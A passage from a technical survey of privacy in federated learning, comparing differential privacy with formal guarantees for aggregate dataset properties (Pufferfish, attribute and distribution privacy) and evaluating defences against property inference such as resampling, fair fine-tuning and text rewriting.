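Wu and colleagues prove that no budget above zero, however small, can guarantee a limit on the attack's accuracy. In their example, each record has a public feature that is either 1 or −1, and its secret label is always the same as the feature. The trainer randomly flips some labels, as in randomised response, and the model predicts whichever noisy label is more common for each feature. With n records, half of each kind, the attack's expected accuracy is at least

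$$1-2\exp\left(-n\left(\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}-\frac12\right)^2\right)$$

At a privacy budget of 0.1, the trainer flips 47.5% of the labels, yet with 10,000 records the attack is still at least 99.6% accurate. The model has learned the rule that connects features to labels, and that rule reveals every label, even though changing any one label would rarely have changed the model.

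An attacker who already knew the rule could do just as well without the model. Wu and colleagues therefore count only the accuracy an attacker gains over the best possible predictor that has never seen the training labels. If the labels are independent of one another and δ is zero, this gain has the same upper limit as an attacker's advantage in the guessing game about a single record, which is about 5 percentage points for a privacy budget of 0.1. They conclude that recovering labels is not in itself a privacy violation.

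Wu and colleagues also tested the attack on a million online ad records, about 97% of which showed no click. An attacker who always guesses "no click" is right about 97% of the time without learning anything about a particular user. When they gave the rare clicks more weight, the attack did no better than their estimated baseline at budgets of 2 or less. But the models were useless at those budgets, because they predicted clicks less well than a constant guess.

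This way of measuring leakage is sensible for individual labels, but it assumes that the attacker already knows what a client may most want to keep secret. The baseline attacker knows how labels depend on features. If the features are secret too, Wu and colleagues' baseline is to guess the most common label every time, which assumes that the attacker knows which label that is. Discovering that 97% of ads get no clicks therefore doesn't count as a leak, though an advertiser that trains a model with its competitors might want to keep that figure secret.

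### Facts that only one client's data can reveal

Mary's premiums would have risen even if the study had used other people's data, because that data would also have shown that smoking causes cancer. A hospital's patient mix, however, is specific to that hospital. Data from other hospitals might allow a rough guess, but a server cannot measure the mix without something that depends on this hospital's data, so the hospital could have kept its mix private by staying out of the federation.

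Dwork's principle therefore leads to different conclusions for patients and hospitals. The table shows whether a server would still learn each of four facts if one person, or the whole client, had not taken part.

| Fact | Without one person's data | Without the client's data |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers are more likely to get cancer | Still learns it | Still learns it |
| 30% of a hospital's records are pneumonia cases | Still learns it | Does not learn it |
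| A factory's pumps often fail | Still learns it | Does not learn it |
| A phone's owner has high blood pressure | Does not learn it | Does not learn it |

On a phone, record-level privacy can fail to give individuals even the protection Dwork promises, because Dwork describes a database in which each row holds a different person's data.

### The argument that property inference is mostly harmless

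Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, argues that property inference poses no significant privacy risk. Data protection has traditionally been concerned with identity disclosure, which links a record to a person, and attribute disclosure, which reveals something confidential about a person. Property inference normally does neither. In the paper's examples, which come from earlier attacks, the attacker learns whether a classifier's training data included Google traffic, whether its training images were noisy, or whether an image generator learned mainly from pictures of white men. Such facts may embarrass whoever trained the model, but they reveal hardly anything about any one person in the data.

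Domingo-Ferrer worries that European regulation treats releasing a trained model as though it were nearly as risky as releasing the data. Developers might then try to prevent an unlikely harm by adding noise that lowers a model's accuracy by ten percentage points or more. An auditor could even use property inference to check whether training data were biased.

Domingo-Ferrer acknowledges an exception to this argument. If a federated client's data concern only one person or a few people, as when a smartphone trains on its owner's health measurements, a property of the dataset can be a property of a person. This exception covers much of the federated learning done on phones, and the attack on emoji reports shows that the risk is real.

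Domingo-Ferrer's account of membership inference suggests another exception. If everyone in a dataset has the same disease, learning that someone is in it reveals their diagnosis. Conversely, neighbours may already know who attends a small clinic, so learning that 95% of its patients have a certain disease would tell them a lot about each one. Learning that 30% have it would tell them much less. Patients might consider either disclosure a breach, but neither counts as one under differential privacy, because one patient's record hardly affects the percentage.

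### Business secrets and harm to groups

Domingo-Ferrer's argument is about the people in the data, but a company may still have reason to worry, because it can lose something valuable even if no customer is worse off. Suri and Evans give the example of competitors that train a model together, where one might try to learn about another's data. They also mention that an attacker might infer the volume of a company's transactions from its fraud-detection model.

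Revealing an aggregate about a company's operations is a matter of business confidentiality, and the company can decide whether the benefit justifies it. A pump operator could reveal its failure rate in return for a better fault detector. A hospital may make the same choice about its own commercial secrets, but not about its patients' diagnoses.

Keeping a business secret is not always in the public interest. Suri and Evans describe an attacker who infers the racial makeup of the data used to train a lender's scoring model. The lender may consider this confidential, but applicants may want to know whether the training data included people like them.

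Some aggregates can harm people who are not in the data. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (Chen and Ohrimenko, 2023) suggests that a hospital sharing treatment data might want to hide its patients' demographics, to avoid unfounded claims that a disease is connected with a particular group. An unusual patient mix may only reflect who lives nearby. Mary at least got accurate information about smoking in return for her higher premiums, but a false claim about an ethnic group has no such benefit for its members. Neither an individual patient nor the hospital can consent to that risk on the group's behalf.

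Chen and Ohrimenko give the example of Lebanon. The census of 1932 revealed the religious makeup of the population, and the country had not held another by 2019 because the religious balance was so sensitive. Differential privacy would not have solved this problem. Adding noise of a few dozen people to the counts could help hide one person's religion, but it would barely change each religion's share in a country of millions. Avoiding a census protects the aggregate, but it also gives up everything else a census could have revealed.

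Deciding which aggregates to protect is difficult because models are supposed to learn from them. Suri and Evans acknowledge that distribution inference is hard to distinguish from the ordinary purpose of machine learning. Domingo-Ferrer defines the target of such inference as a property that the model's producer "did not intend to share", so the same calculation can be an attack on one client and a legitimate analysis of another. The formal protections for aggregates therefore depend on the client specifying what it wants to keep secret, since mathematics alone cannot determine this.

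### How to choose the unit of privacy

In their draft, Near and colleagues advise organisations to think carefully about the unit of privacy, which they describe as in many ways more important than ε. They give the example of a coffee stand that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to one customer. If the unit is a single sale, differential privacy protects against someone who wants to know whether the total was 632 or 633, but not against someone who wants to know whether this customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200. If the unit is the customer, it protects against both.

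Protecting single sales is event-level privacy, like Apple's guarantee for single emoji. According to the draft, this can hide one taxi trip without hiding where the passenger lives, or one electricity meter reading without hiding the heavy use that suggests Bitcoin mining.

To check whether a unit is adequate, the draft recommends the following steps.

1. Start with the individual user as the unit.
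2. Describe each possible harm as two situations that an attacker would like to tell apart.
3. Check whether the datasets in those two situations are neighbours under the chosen unit. If they are not, the guarantee does not cover that harm.

An organisation can also protect users by limiting how many events each one contributes. A limit of k events in total gives user-level protection, but it multiplies the sensitivity by k, so the same privacy budget requires more noise. A daily limit is weaker because it protects what someone does on one day but not what they do every day.

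The draft calls user-level privacy the safest default. A hospital's users are presumably its patients, so this default does not protect the patient mix. The three-step check would reveal the problem, because datasets with different patient mixes are generally not neighbours. But a hospital that adopted the default without running the check could easily miss it.

The draft's table of common units lists only events and users, not organisations. The draft's abstract referred to privacy loss to individuals, but the abstract of the final version, published by Near and colleagues in March 2025, refers to "entities". That word could include a hospital or a company, although one word in an abstract is weak evidence that NIST had them in mind.

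Choosing the whole hospital as the unit of privacy would cover its patient mix. But the draft describes a budget of 1 or less as a conservative setting that gives strong protection in most cases, and in a small federation the client-level noise needed to meet that budget would usually ruin the model.

### Clients that send their label counts openly

Some training methods, such as *Federated Mixture of Experts*, openly use clients' label counts or label distributions. The server could often infer this information anyway, but that doesn't show that clients are willing to share it. Asking openly has the advantage that a client can refuse if it considers its label distribution confidential.

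Sending exact counts can also make individuals less protected. If a hospital reports its counts before and after admitting one patient, the difference reveals that patient's label, and noise in the model updates cannot prevent this. Near and colleagues warn in their draft that differential privacy in one release does not reduce the risk from another release based on the same data. A client that sends exact label counts alongside noisy updates therefore has no record-level guarantee for the two combined, even if the updates alone satisfy one. Adding noise to the counts would restore the guarantee for patients, but a large hospital's label distribution would still be easy to estimate.

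## Which guarantees are written for aggregate properties?

Differential privacy covers a patient's whole record, so a hospital does not have to specify which facts in it are secret. To protect an aggregate without hiding everything else about its data, however, the hospital has to specify the aggregate. Several formal guarantees protect a secret specified in this way. They apply the inequality of differential privacy to two situations, such as one in which 30% of the hospital's patients have pneumonia and one in which 40% do, rather than to two datasets that differ in one record. Any output must be almost equally likely in both situations. In practice, the methods that achieve this mostly protect a few published statistics, not a trained model or a series of federated updates.

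### Naming the secret

Kifer and Machanavajjhala introduced the general framework, Pufferfish privacy, in 2012. The data holder makes three choices:

1. the possible secrets, such as "30% of our patients have pneumonia" and "40% of our patients have pneumonia"
2. the pairs of secrets that an attacker must not be able to tell apart
3. the probability distributions that could plausibly have produced the data.

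A mechanism M then has to satisfy, for every chosen pair of secrets sᵢ and sⱼ, every plausible distribution θ and every set A of outputs,

$$\Pr[M(X)\in A\mid s_i,\theta]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(X)\in A\mid s_j,\theta]+\delta$$

The dataset X is random here, so the probabilities reflect the attacker's uncertainty about the data as well as any noise that M adds. Differential privacy relies on the noise alone, because its guarantee must hold even against an attacker who knows every record but one.

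Kifer and Machanavajjhala left open how to apply their framework to aggregates in general. Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2020), in *Attribute Privacy*, proposed two definitions. Dataset attribute privacy hides a fact about the records someone holds. For example, a hospital can hide what share of its patients have a disease even if everyone knows how common the disease is in the country. Distributional attribute privacy hides a fact about the process that generated the records, such as the effectiveness of a drug a company is testing. A federated client that wants to hide its label distribution needs the first kind.

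To provide it, Zhang and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the statistic F that the data holder releases. They measure how far its expected value moves when the secret changes:

$$\Delta=\max\big|\operatorname{E}[F(X)\mid s_i]-\operatorname{E}[F(X)\mid s_j]\big|$$

and set the variance of the noise to

$$\sigma^2=2\ln(1.25/\delta)\left(\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\right)^2-\operatorname{Var}(F(X)\mid\text{secret})$$

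or to zero if this is negative. The subtraction gives credit for the natural variation in the data, which already hides part of the difference.

Suppose the hospital publishes its average length of stay. Pneumonia patients stay eight days on average and other patients four, so the expected average is 5.2 days if 30% have pneumonia and 5.6 days if 40% do. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.001, hiding this 0.4-day difference requires a total standard deviation of about 1.5 days. If the hospital has 10,000 patients and caps each recorded stay at 30 days, record-level privacy with the same parameters would need noise with a standard deviation of only about 16 minutes.

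Under this definition, a clinic with only ten patients might not need to add noise, because its average length of stay already varies by chance. If stays among patients of the same type have a standard deviation of five days, the average of ten stays has a standard deviation of about 1.6 days. The clinic could then publish its exact average, but anyone who knew nine of the stays could calculate the tenth. A guarantee for an aggregate therefore does not necessarily protect individual records.

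### Comparing distributions directly

Kawamoto and Murakami (2018), in *Local Obfuscation Mechanisms for Hiding Probability Distributions*, start from two distributions instead of two secrets. In their main example, a phone sends its location to a service that finds nearby shops, and its user wants to hide whether they are at home. The locations of people at home follow one distribution, λ, and those of people who are out follow another, λ′. The phone puts its true location x through a randomised procedure, A. If x comes from λ, the probability that the report falls in a set R is

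$$A^{\#}(\lambda)[R]=\sum_x\lambda[x]\,\Pr[A(x)\in R]$$

The procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-distribution privacy for a chosen set Ψ of pairs of distributions if, for every pair (λ, λ′) in Ψ and every set R of possible reports,

$$A^{\#}(\lambda)[R]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,A^{\#}(\lambda')[R]+\delta$$

When δ is zero, no report can change an attacker's odds between the two distributions by more than a factor of e^ε. With ε = 0.1, an attacker who thought the user was twice as likely to be out as at home could come to think they were at most about 2.2 times as likely.

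Kawamoto and Murakami prove that if a procedure satisfies ε-differential privacy for any two input values, it also satisfies distribution privacy with the same ε. This does not solve the hospital's problem, because the result covers a single report and budgets add up over independent reports. Suppose the hospital randomises each pneumonia label with a budget of 1. One noisy label changes an attacker's odds between a 30% and a 40% pneumonia share by at most about 11%. But for 10,000 labels, the total budget for distinguishing those shares is about 1,070, which is too large to limit an attacker in practice.

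Kawamoto and Murakami hide a distribution with less noise by having the phone send a slightly altered location together with several random dummies. In tests on location data from Manhattan, this gave users better results than randomised response or ordinary noise for the same protection. Dummies work well in a search for shops, where the user can ignore the irrelevant results, but they would work badly in federated averaging, because the server could not leave out the fake updates without knowing which ones they were.

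### Scaling noise to the distance between distributions

Chen and Ohrimenko apply the same definition to whole datasets, so x stands for all of the hospital's records. The hospital chooses which pneumonia shares to make hard to tell apart by choosing the pairs in Ψ. It might include every pair of distributions whose pneumonia shares differ by at most 10 percentage points.

Their first method adapts an earlier one, the Wasserstein mechanism. Let μ and ν be the distributions of the released statistic in the two situations. Turning μ into ν means moving probability from some values to others, and there are usually many ways to do it. The ∞-Wasserstein distance is the longest move in the plan that keeps its longest move as short as possible:

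$$W_\infty(\mu,\nu)=\inf_{\gamma}\;\max_{(x,y)\in\operatorname{supp}(\gamma)}\lVert x-y\rVert_1$$

where each γ is one such plan. Laplace noise of scale W∞/ε, for the largest distance among the chosen pairs, guarantees ε-distribution privacy.

If the hospital releases the pneumonia share, the distance between 30% and 40% is 10 percentage points. With ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14 points, the same as for a noisy count with a record-level budget of 0.001. Specifying the secret therefore does not reduce the noise when the released statistic is the secret. It helps when the statistic is only loosely related to the secret, because the distance, and so the noise, may then be small.

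Rare extreme values can make the distance needlessly large. In an example by Chen and Ohrimenko, a tenth of the probability has to move from 100 to 3 and the rest has to move by at most 1, so the distance is 97. Their approximate version ignores that tenth and scales the noise to 1. This raises δ to 0.1, which is far too high for most uses, but the same approach works when the ignored share is much smaller.

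Wasserstein distances can be very hard to compute. The Expected Value mechanism avoids them by assuming that changing the secret shifts the statistic's distribution without altering its shape. The noise then depends only on the distance between the means before and after the shift. If the data holder releases several statistics that all shift along one known direction, a variant adds noise only along that direction. Another variant subtracts natural variation, as Zhang and colleagues do for a single statistic.

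### The test on 100 census records

Chen and Ohrimenko tested these variants on US census data from 1994. Each release described 100 people with five numbers: their average age, average years of education, average weekly working hours, the number who were women, and the number who had never married. The secret was the share who earned more than $50,000, and the attacker had to decide whether it was 45% or 55%.

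The table gives the L2 error at δ = 0.001, which is the straight-line distance between the five true numbers and the five released ones.

| Method | ε = 0.2 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Group privacy for all 100 records | 7,395 | 1,540 | 293 |
| Expected Value, noise in every direction | 177 | 35 | 7.1 |
| Expected Value, noise in one direction, less natural variation | 70 | 13 | 1.2 |

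Part of the large improvement over group privacy comes from a crude baseline. Replacing ten randomly chosen low earners with ten random high earners turns a random group with a 45% share of high earners into a random group with a 55% share. Group privacy for ten records would therefore be enough to hide the difference, with an error of about 154 at ε = 1. The two Expected Value variants would still be about 4 and 11 times as accurate.

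An error of 35 is large. It corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about 16 on each of the five numbers, including the average years of education, so the released average could easily be negative. The one-directional variant is more useful. An average changes much less than a count when ten of the 100 people change, so most of the variant's noise probably falls on the two counts and leaves the averages fairly accurate.

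Without a defence, a logistic regression trained on 200 simulated datasets identified the correct share 75% of the time. With the mechanisms at ε = 0.1, its accuracy fell to near 50%, consistent with the guarantee, which limits any attacker to about 52.5% at that budget. But the noise is inversely proportional to ε, so the errors would be about 350 and 140 at that budget, not 35 and 13. With noise in every direction, the count of women among 100 people would typically be wrong by more than 100.

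A privacy budget of 1 would be a better compromise. It formally limits an attacker's accuracy to 73%, barely below that of the undefended attack, but Gaussian noise protects better than this limit guarantees. If the assumptions about the data are right, adding noise in every direction would keep even an ideal attacker to about 55% accuracy.

The one-directional variant sometimes needed less noise than ordinary record-level privacy, which does not protect the share. At ε = 1, this was true when the two possible shares of high earners differed by up to 12 percentage points, or when the two possible shares of private-sector workers differed by up to 28 points. This is partly because the dataset was small. Record-level noise on an average shrinks as a dataset grows, while the noise needed to hide the share stays about the same.

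### What the client has to know and give up

Guarantees written for aggregate properties require a client to specify in advance which properties to hide. Hiding the share of high earners does not necessarily hide the share of private-sector workers, and hiding both generally requires more noise. Client-level differential privacy does not require the client to choose, because it covers every property of the client's data.

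The client also has to model how its data would look if the secret were different. Chen and Ohrimenko did this by drawing 1,000 random groups from more than 25,000 other records in the same census dataset. A hospital would need comparable records, or an expert who could describe how pneumonia affects everything it intends to release. Mistakes in the model weaken the guarantee. If the true and assumed probabilities of an output can differ by a factor of e^λ, the budget rises from ε to ε + 2λ. A factor of 1.65 would raise a budget of 1 to 2 and would also increase δ.

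The client also has to blur everything that noticeably changes with the secret, including useful information. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) describes the same conflict in online advertising, where the secret might be the share of an ad's audience with a sensitive attribute. The paper applies attribute privacy to the statistics that advertisers receive and finds that any minimally useful system must reveal something new about its audiences. A platform can at best choose what to reveal, and current systems give it very little control over that.

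### Why federated updates are harder to protect

A federated update is also a statistic, so the definition of distribution privacy applies to it, but it is hard to work out how much noise the update needs. For an average age, the client can estimate how much the number changes when the secret changes. An update may have millions of entries, and how each one changes with the secret depends on the current model, the training settings and the rest of the data. Suri and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that Chen and Ohrimenko's defence does not apply to trained models.

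Even if the client could measure the shift, the noise needed to hide it might interfere with training. In the earlier DP-SGD example, hiding a 10-point rise in the pneumonia share with ε = 1 and δ = 0.001 would take about 48 times as much noise as DP-SGD added along the direction in which the share moves the gradient. The client could leave the other directions alone, but this one reflects the difference between pneumonia and healthy records, which the model needs to learn.

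Repeated updates cause a subtler problem. Suppose the ten-patient clinic publishes three exact averages: the length of stay for all patients (a), for pneumonia patients (b) and for the rest (c). Each number alone reveals little about the pneumonia share, but together they give it exactly:

$$\text{share}=\frac{a-c}{b-c}$$

The natural variation in the data that hides the share of records with some property in one release can cancel out across several. Differential privacy lets a client add up the privacy budgets of different releases from the same data, but guarantees that rely on uncertainty about the data do not generally allow this. A federated client uses the same records in every round, so such a guarantee would require analyzing all its updates together.

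*Sliced Rényi Pufferfish Privacy* (December 2025) extends Pufferfish to training with clipped gradients and added noise, and stresses that privacy losses accumulate over training steps differently than in differential privacy. To protect its label distribution this way, a client would still have to specify that distribution as the secret and model how its data depend on it. The guarantee would also have to cover every update the client sends.

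### Resampling the training data

A client can instead change the aggregate before training. If 70% of a client's records describe women and the client wants to hide this, it can discard women's records at random until they make up half of the dataset. A model trained on the remaining records should look much like one trained on data that were balanced from the start.

Suri and colleagues tested this on three tasks. The average accuracy of their attack fell from 85% to below 54% on photographs of celebrities, from 82.5% to below 57% on census records, and from almost 100% to about 60% on X-rays of hands. Random guessing would be 50% accurate. Duplicating records from the smaller group also reduced the leak without discarding data, but an attacker who knew about the defence might infer the original share from the repetition.

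Resampling can also change how well the model performs for different groups. The effect was negligible on the celebrity photographs, but on the X-rays precision rose for some groups and fell for others, by as much as 20%.

A federated client could resample on its own and use the same reduced dataset in every round. The more unequal its classes are, the more records it would have to discard. A pump operator with 20 faults among 400 records would have to discard 360 records to give faults a share of one half. The server could also use the number of remaining records to infer the secret class proportions. If it knows that the site has 400 records but trained on only 40, it can work out that the rarer class has 20 records, or 5%.

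Suri and colleagues considered attackers who estimate how much data the owner discarded. They thought such attackers were unlikely to succeed against a finished model without much better membership inference. A federated server may have an easier task because it often knows how many records each client used, and otherwise it could estimate the number as in Ma and colleagues' attack. The client could train on the same number of records every time, but that number would have to be small enough for its rarest class.

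Two other defences covered by Suri and colleagues have narrower uses. NoSnoop, designed for collaborative learning, mainly hides whether sensitive data are present in a training batch. Property unlearning adjusts a trained model so that a particular attack classifier can no longer infer the secret property from it. The model's owner must first train hundreds or thousands of models to build that classifier, and the protection does not work against other kinds of classifier.

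### Fair fine-tuning

An income-prediction model trained only on men's records may be less accurate for women. An attacker who tests it on both groups can use the difference in accuracy to guess whose data it was trained on. In *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, Naidu (2026) proposes training the model further on women's records, with some of the men's records mixed in. A penalty pushes the model toward equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates for the two groups, which fairness researchers call "equalized odds".

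Naidu proves the bound

$$\text{advantage}\le\Delta_{\text{EO}}\cdot W$$

where Δ_EO is the larger of the two differences in error rates and W, between 0 and 1, measures how much the groups' shares differ between the two possible training sets. But "advantage" here means only the difference in how often the model predicts "yes" for the two possible populations. An attacker who uses the model's accuracy, its confidence scores or its weights can learn more. Even in Naidu's own tests, a very strong penalty left an accuracy gap of 10.8 percentage points when Δ_EO was only 1.3.

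In the main test on census records, fair fine-tuning cut the accuracy gap between men and women from 14.3 to 2.5 points, while the model's accuracy for men fell from 79.6% to 75.7%. DP-SGD with record-level budgets of 1, 2 and 5 left gaps between 13 and 14 points. Fair fine-tuning worked less well on law-school records, where it only halved a 50-point gap between white and non-white students.

Most of the improvement on the census task apparently came from the additional data. The same procedure without the fairness penalty still reduced the gap to 4.2 points. The test also covers only a very simple attack in an extreme case, where the attacker guesses whether the training records all came from men or all from women. When as few as 10% came from the other group, the gap was at most 1.6 points even without a defence, so this test cannot show whether the method hides ordinary differences in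 the shares of men and women. On a similar census task, Suri and colleagues could tell a 50% share of women from a 20% share about 90% of the time by comparing the model with shadow models.

Fair fine-tuning is a poor fit for a federated client. It requires labelled records from the group that the client lacks, and its bound does not cover the model's weights, which the server sees. It also compares groups of people who have the same label, so it does not address the client's label distribution.

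### Rewriting text before sharing it

*QuanText* (Wang, Lin and Fanti, 2026) describes a way to share text without revealing how common a topic, opinion or diagnosis is in it. The method also changes related attributes, such as patients' ages, because an attacker might use them to infer what share of the original texts mentioned diabetes, even if all those texts were removed.

1. It uses a public dataset to construct γ candidate distributions for the attributes.
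2. It finds the k candidates closest to the real distribution and picks one of them at random.
3. A language model rewrites each text to fit the chosen distribution, reusing phrases from the original where possible.

A tweet that is positive about climate policy might become a negative one that still mentions clean energy. When there are several attributes, the method models how they depend on one another and repeats the choice for each part of that model.

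The formal guarantee limits how much the released text can improve an attacker's chance of guessing the secret exactly. With one attribute, the chance can grow by a factor of at most γ/k. For example, it can at most double if the method picks from the closest six of 12 candidates. The limit is much looser for several linked attributes. For the three attributes in the tweet experiment, the formula raises γ/k to the 11th power, so a ratio of 2 allows a factor of 2,048. The guarantee also assumes that the language model always follows its instructions, and it weakens if writing style depends on content.

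Wang and colleagues tested the method on 3,000 tweets and on sets of 600 conversations between patients and doctors. The attacker used a language model to label each released text and counted the labels. In one test on the tweets, reducing γ/k from 12 to 2 raised the attacker's average error from about 1 percentage point to 10, while an overall text-quality score fell from 0.85 to 0.77. Two methods of generating text with differential privacy gave worse protection and less useful text in most settings. The attacker's error against them stayed low and barely changed as the privacy budget fell from 4 to 1.

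The method protects text that a client releases, not its model updates, but its guarantee still holds after any later processing, including training. A client could therefore rewrite its text once, train only on the rewritten version and send ordinary updates, which would all be covered by the same guarantee. This would avoid the need to work out how the secret affects a gradient or to add up privacy budgets over rounds.

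Wang and colleagues did not test this in federated learning. Each client would have to run a capable language model itself, because sending the original text elsewhere would reveal what the method is meant to hide. Their experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters, which a hospital could run more easily than most phones could. The shared model would also learn from partly false records, because hiding how many patients have a disease means changing some diagnoses.
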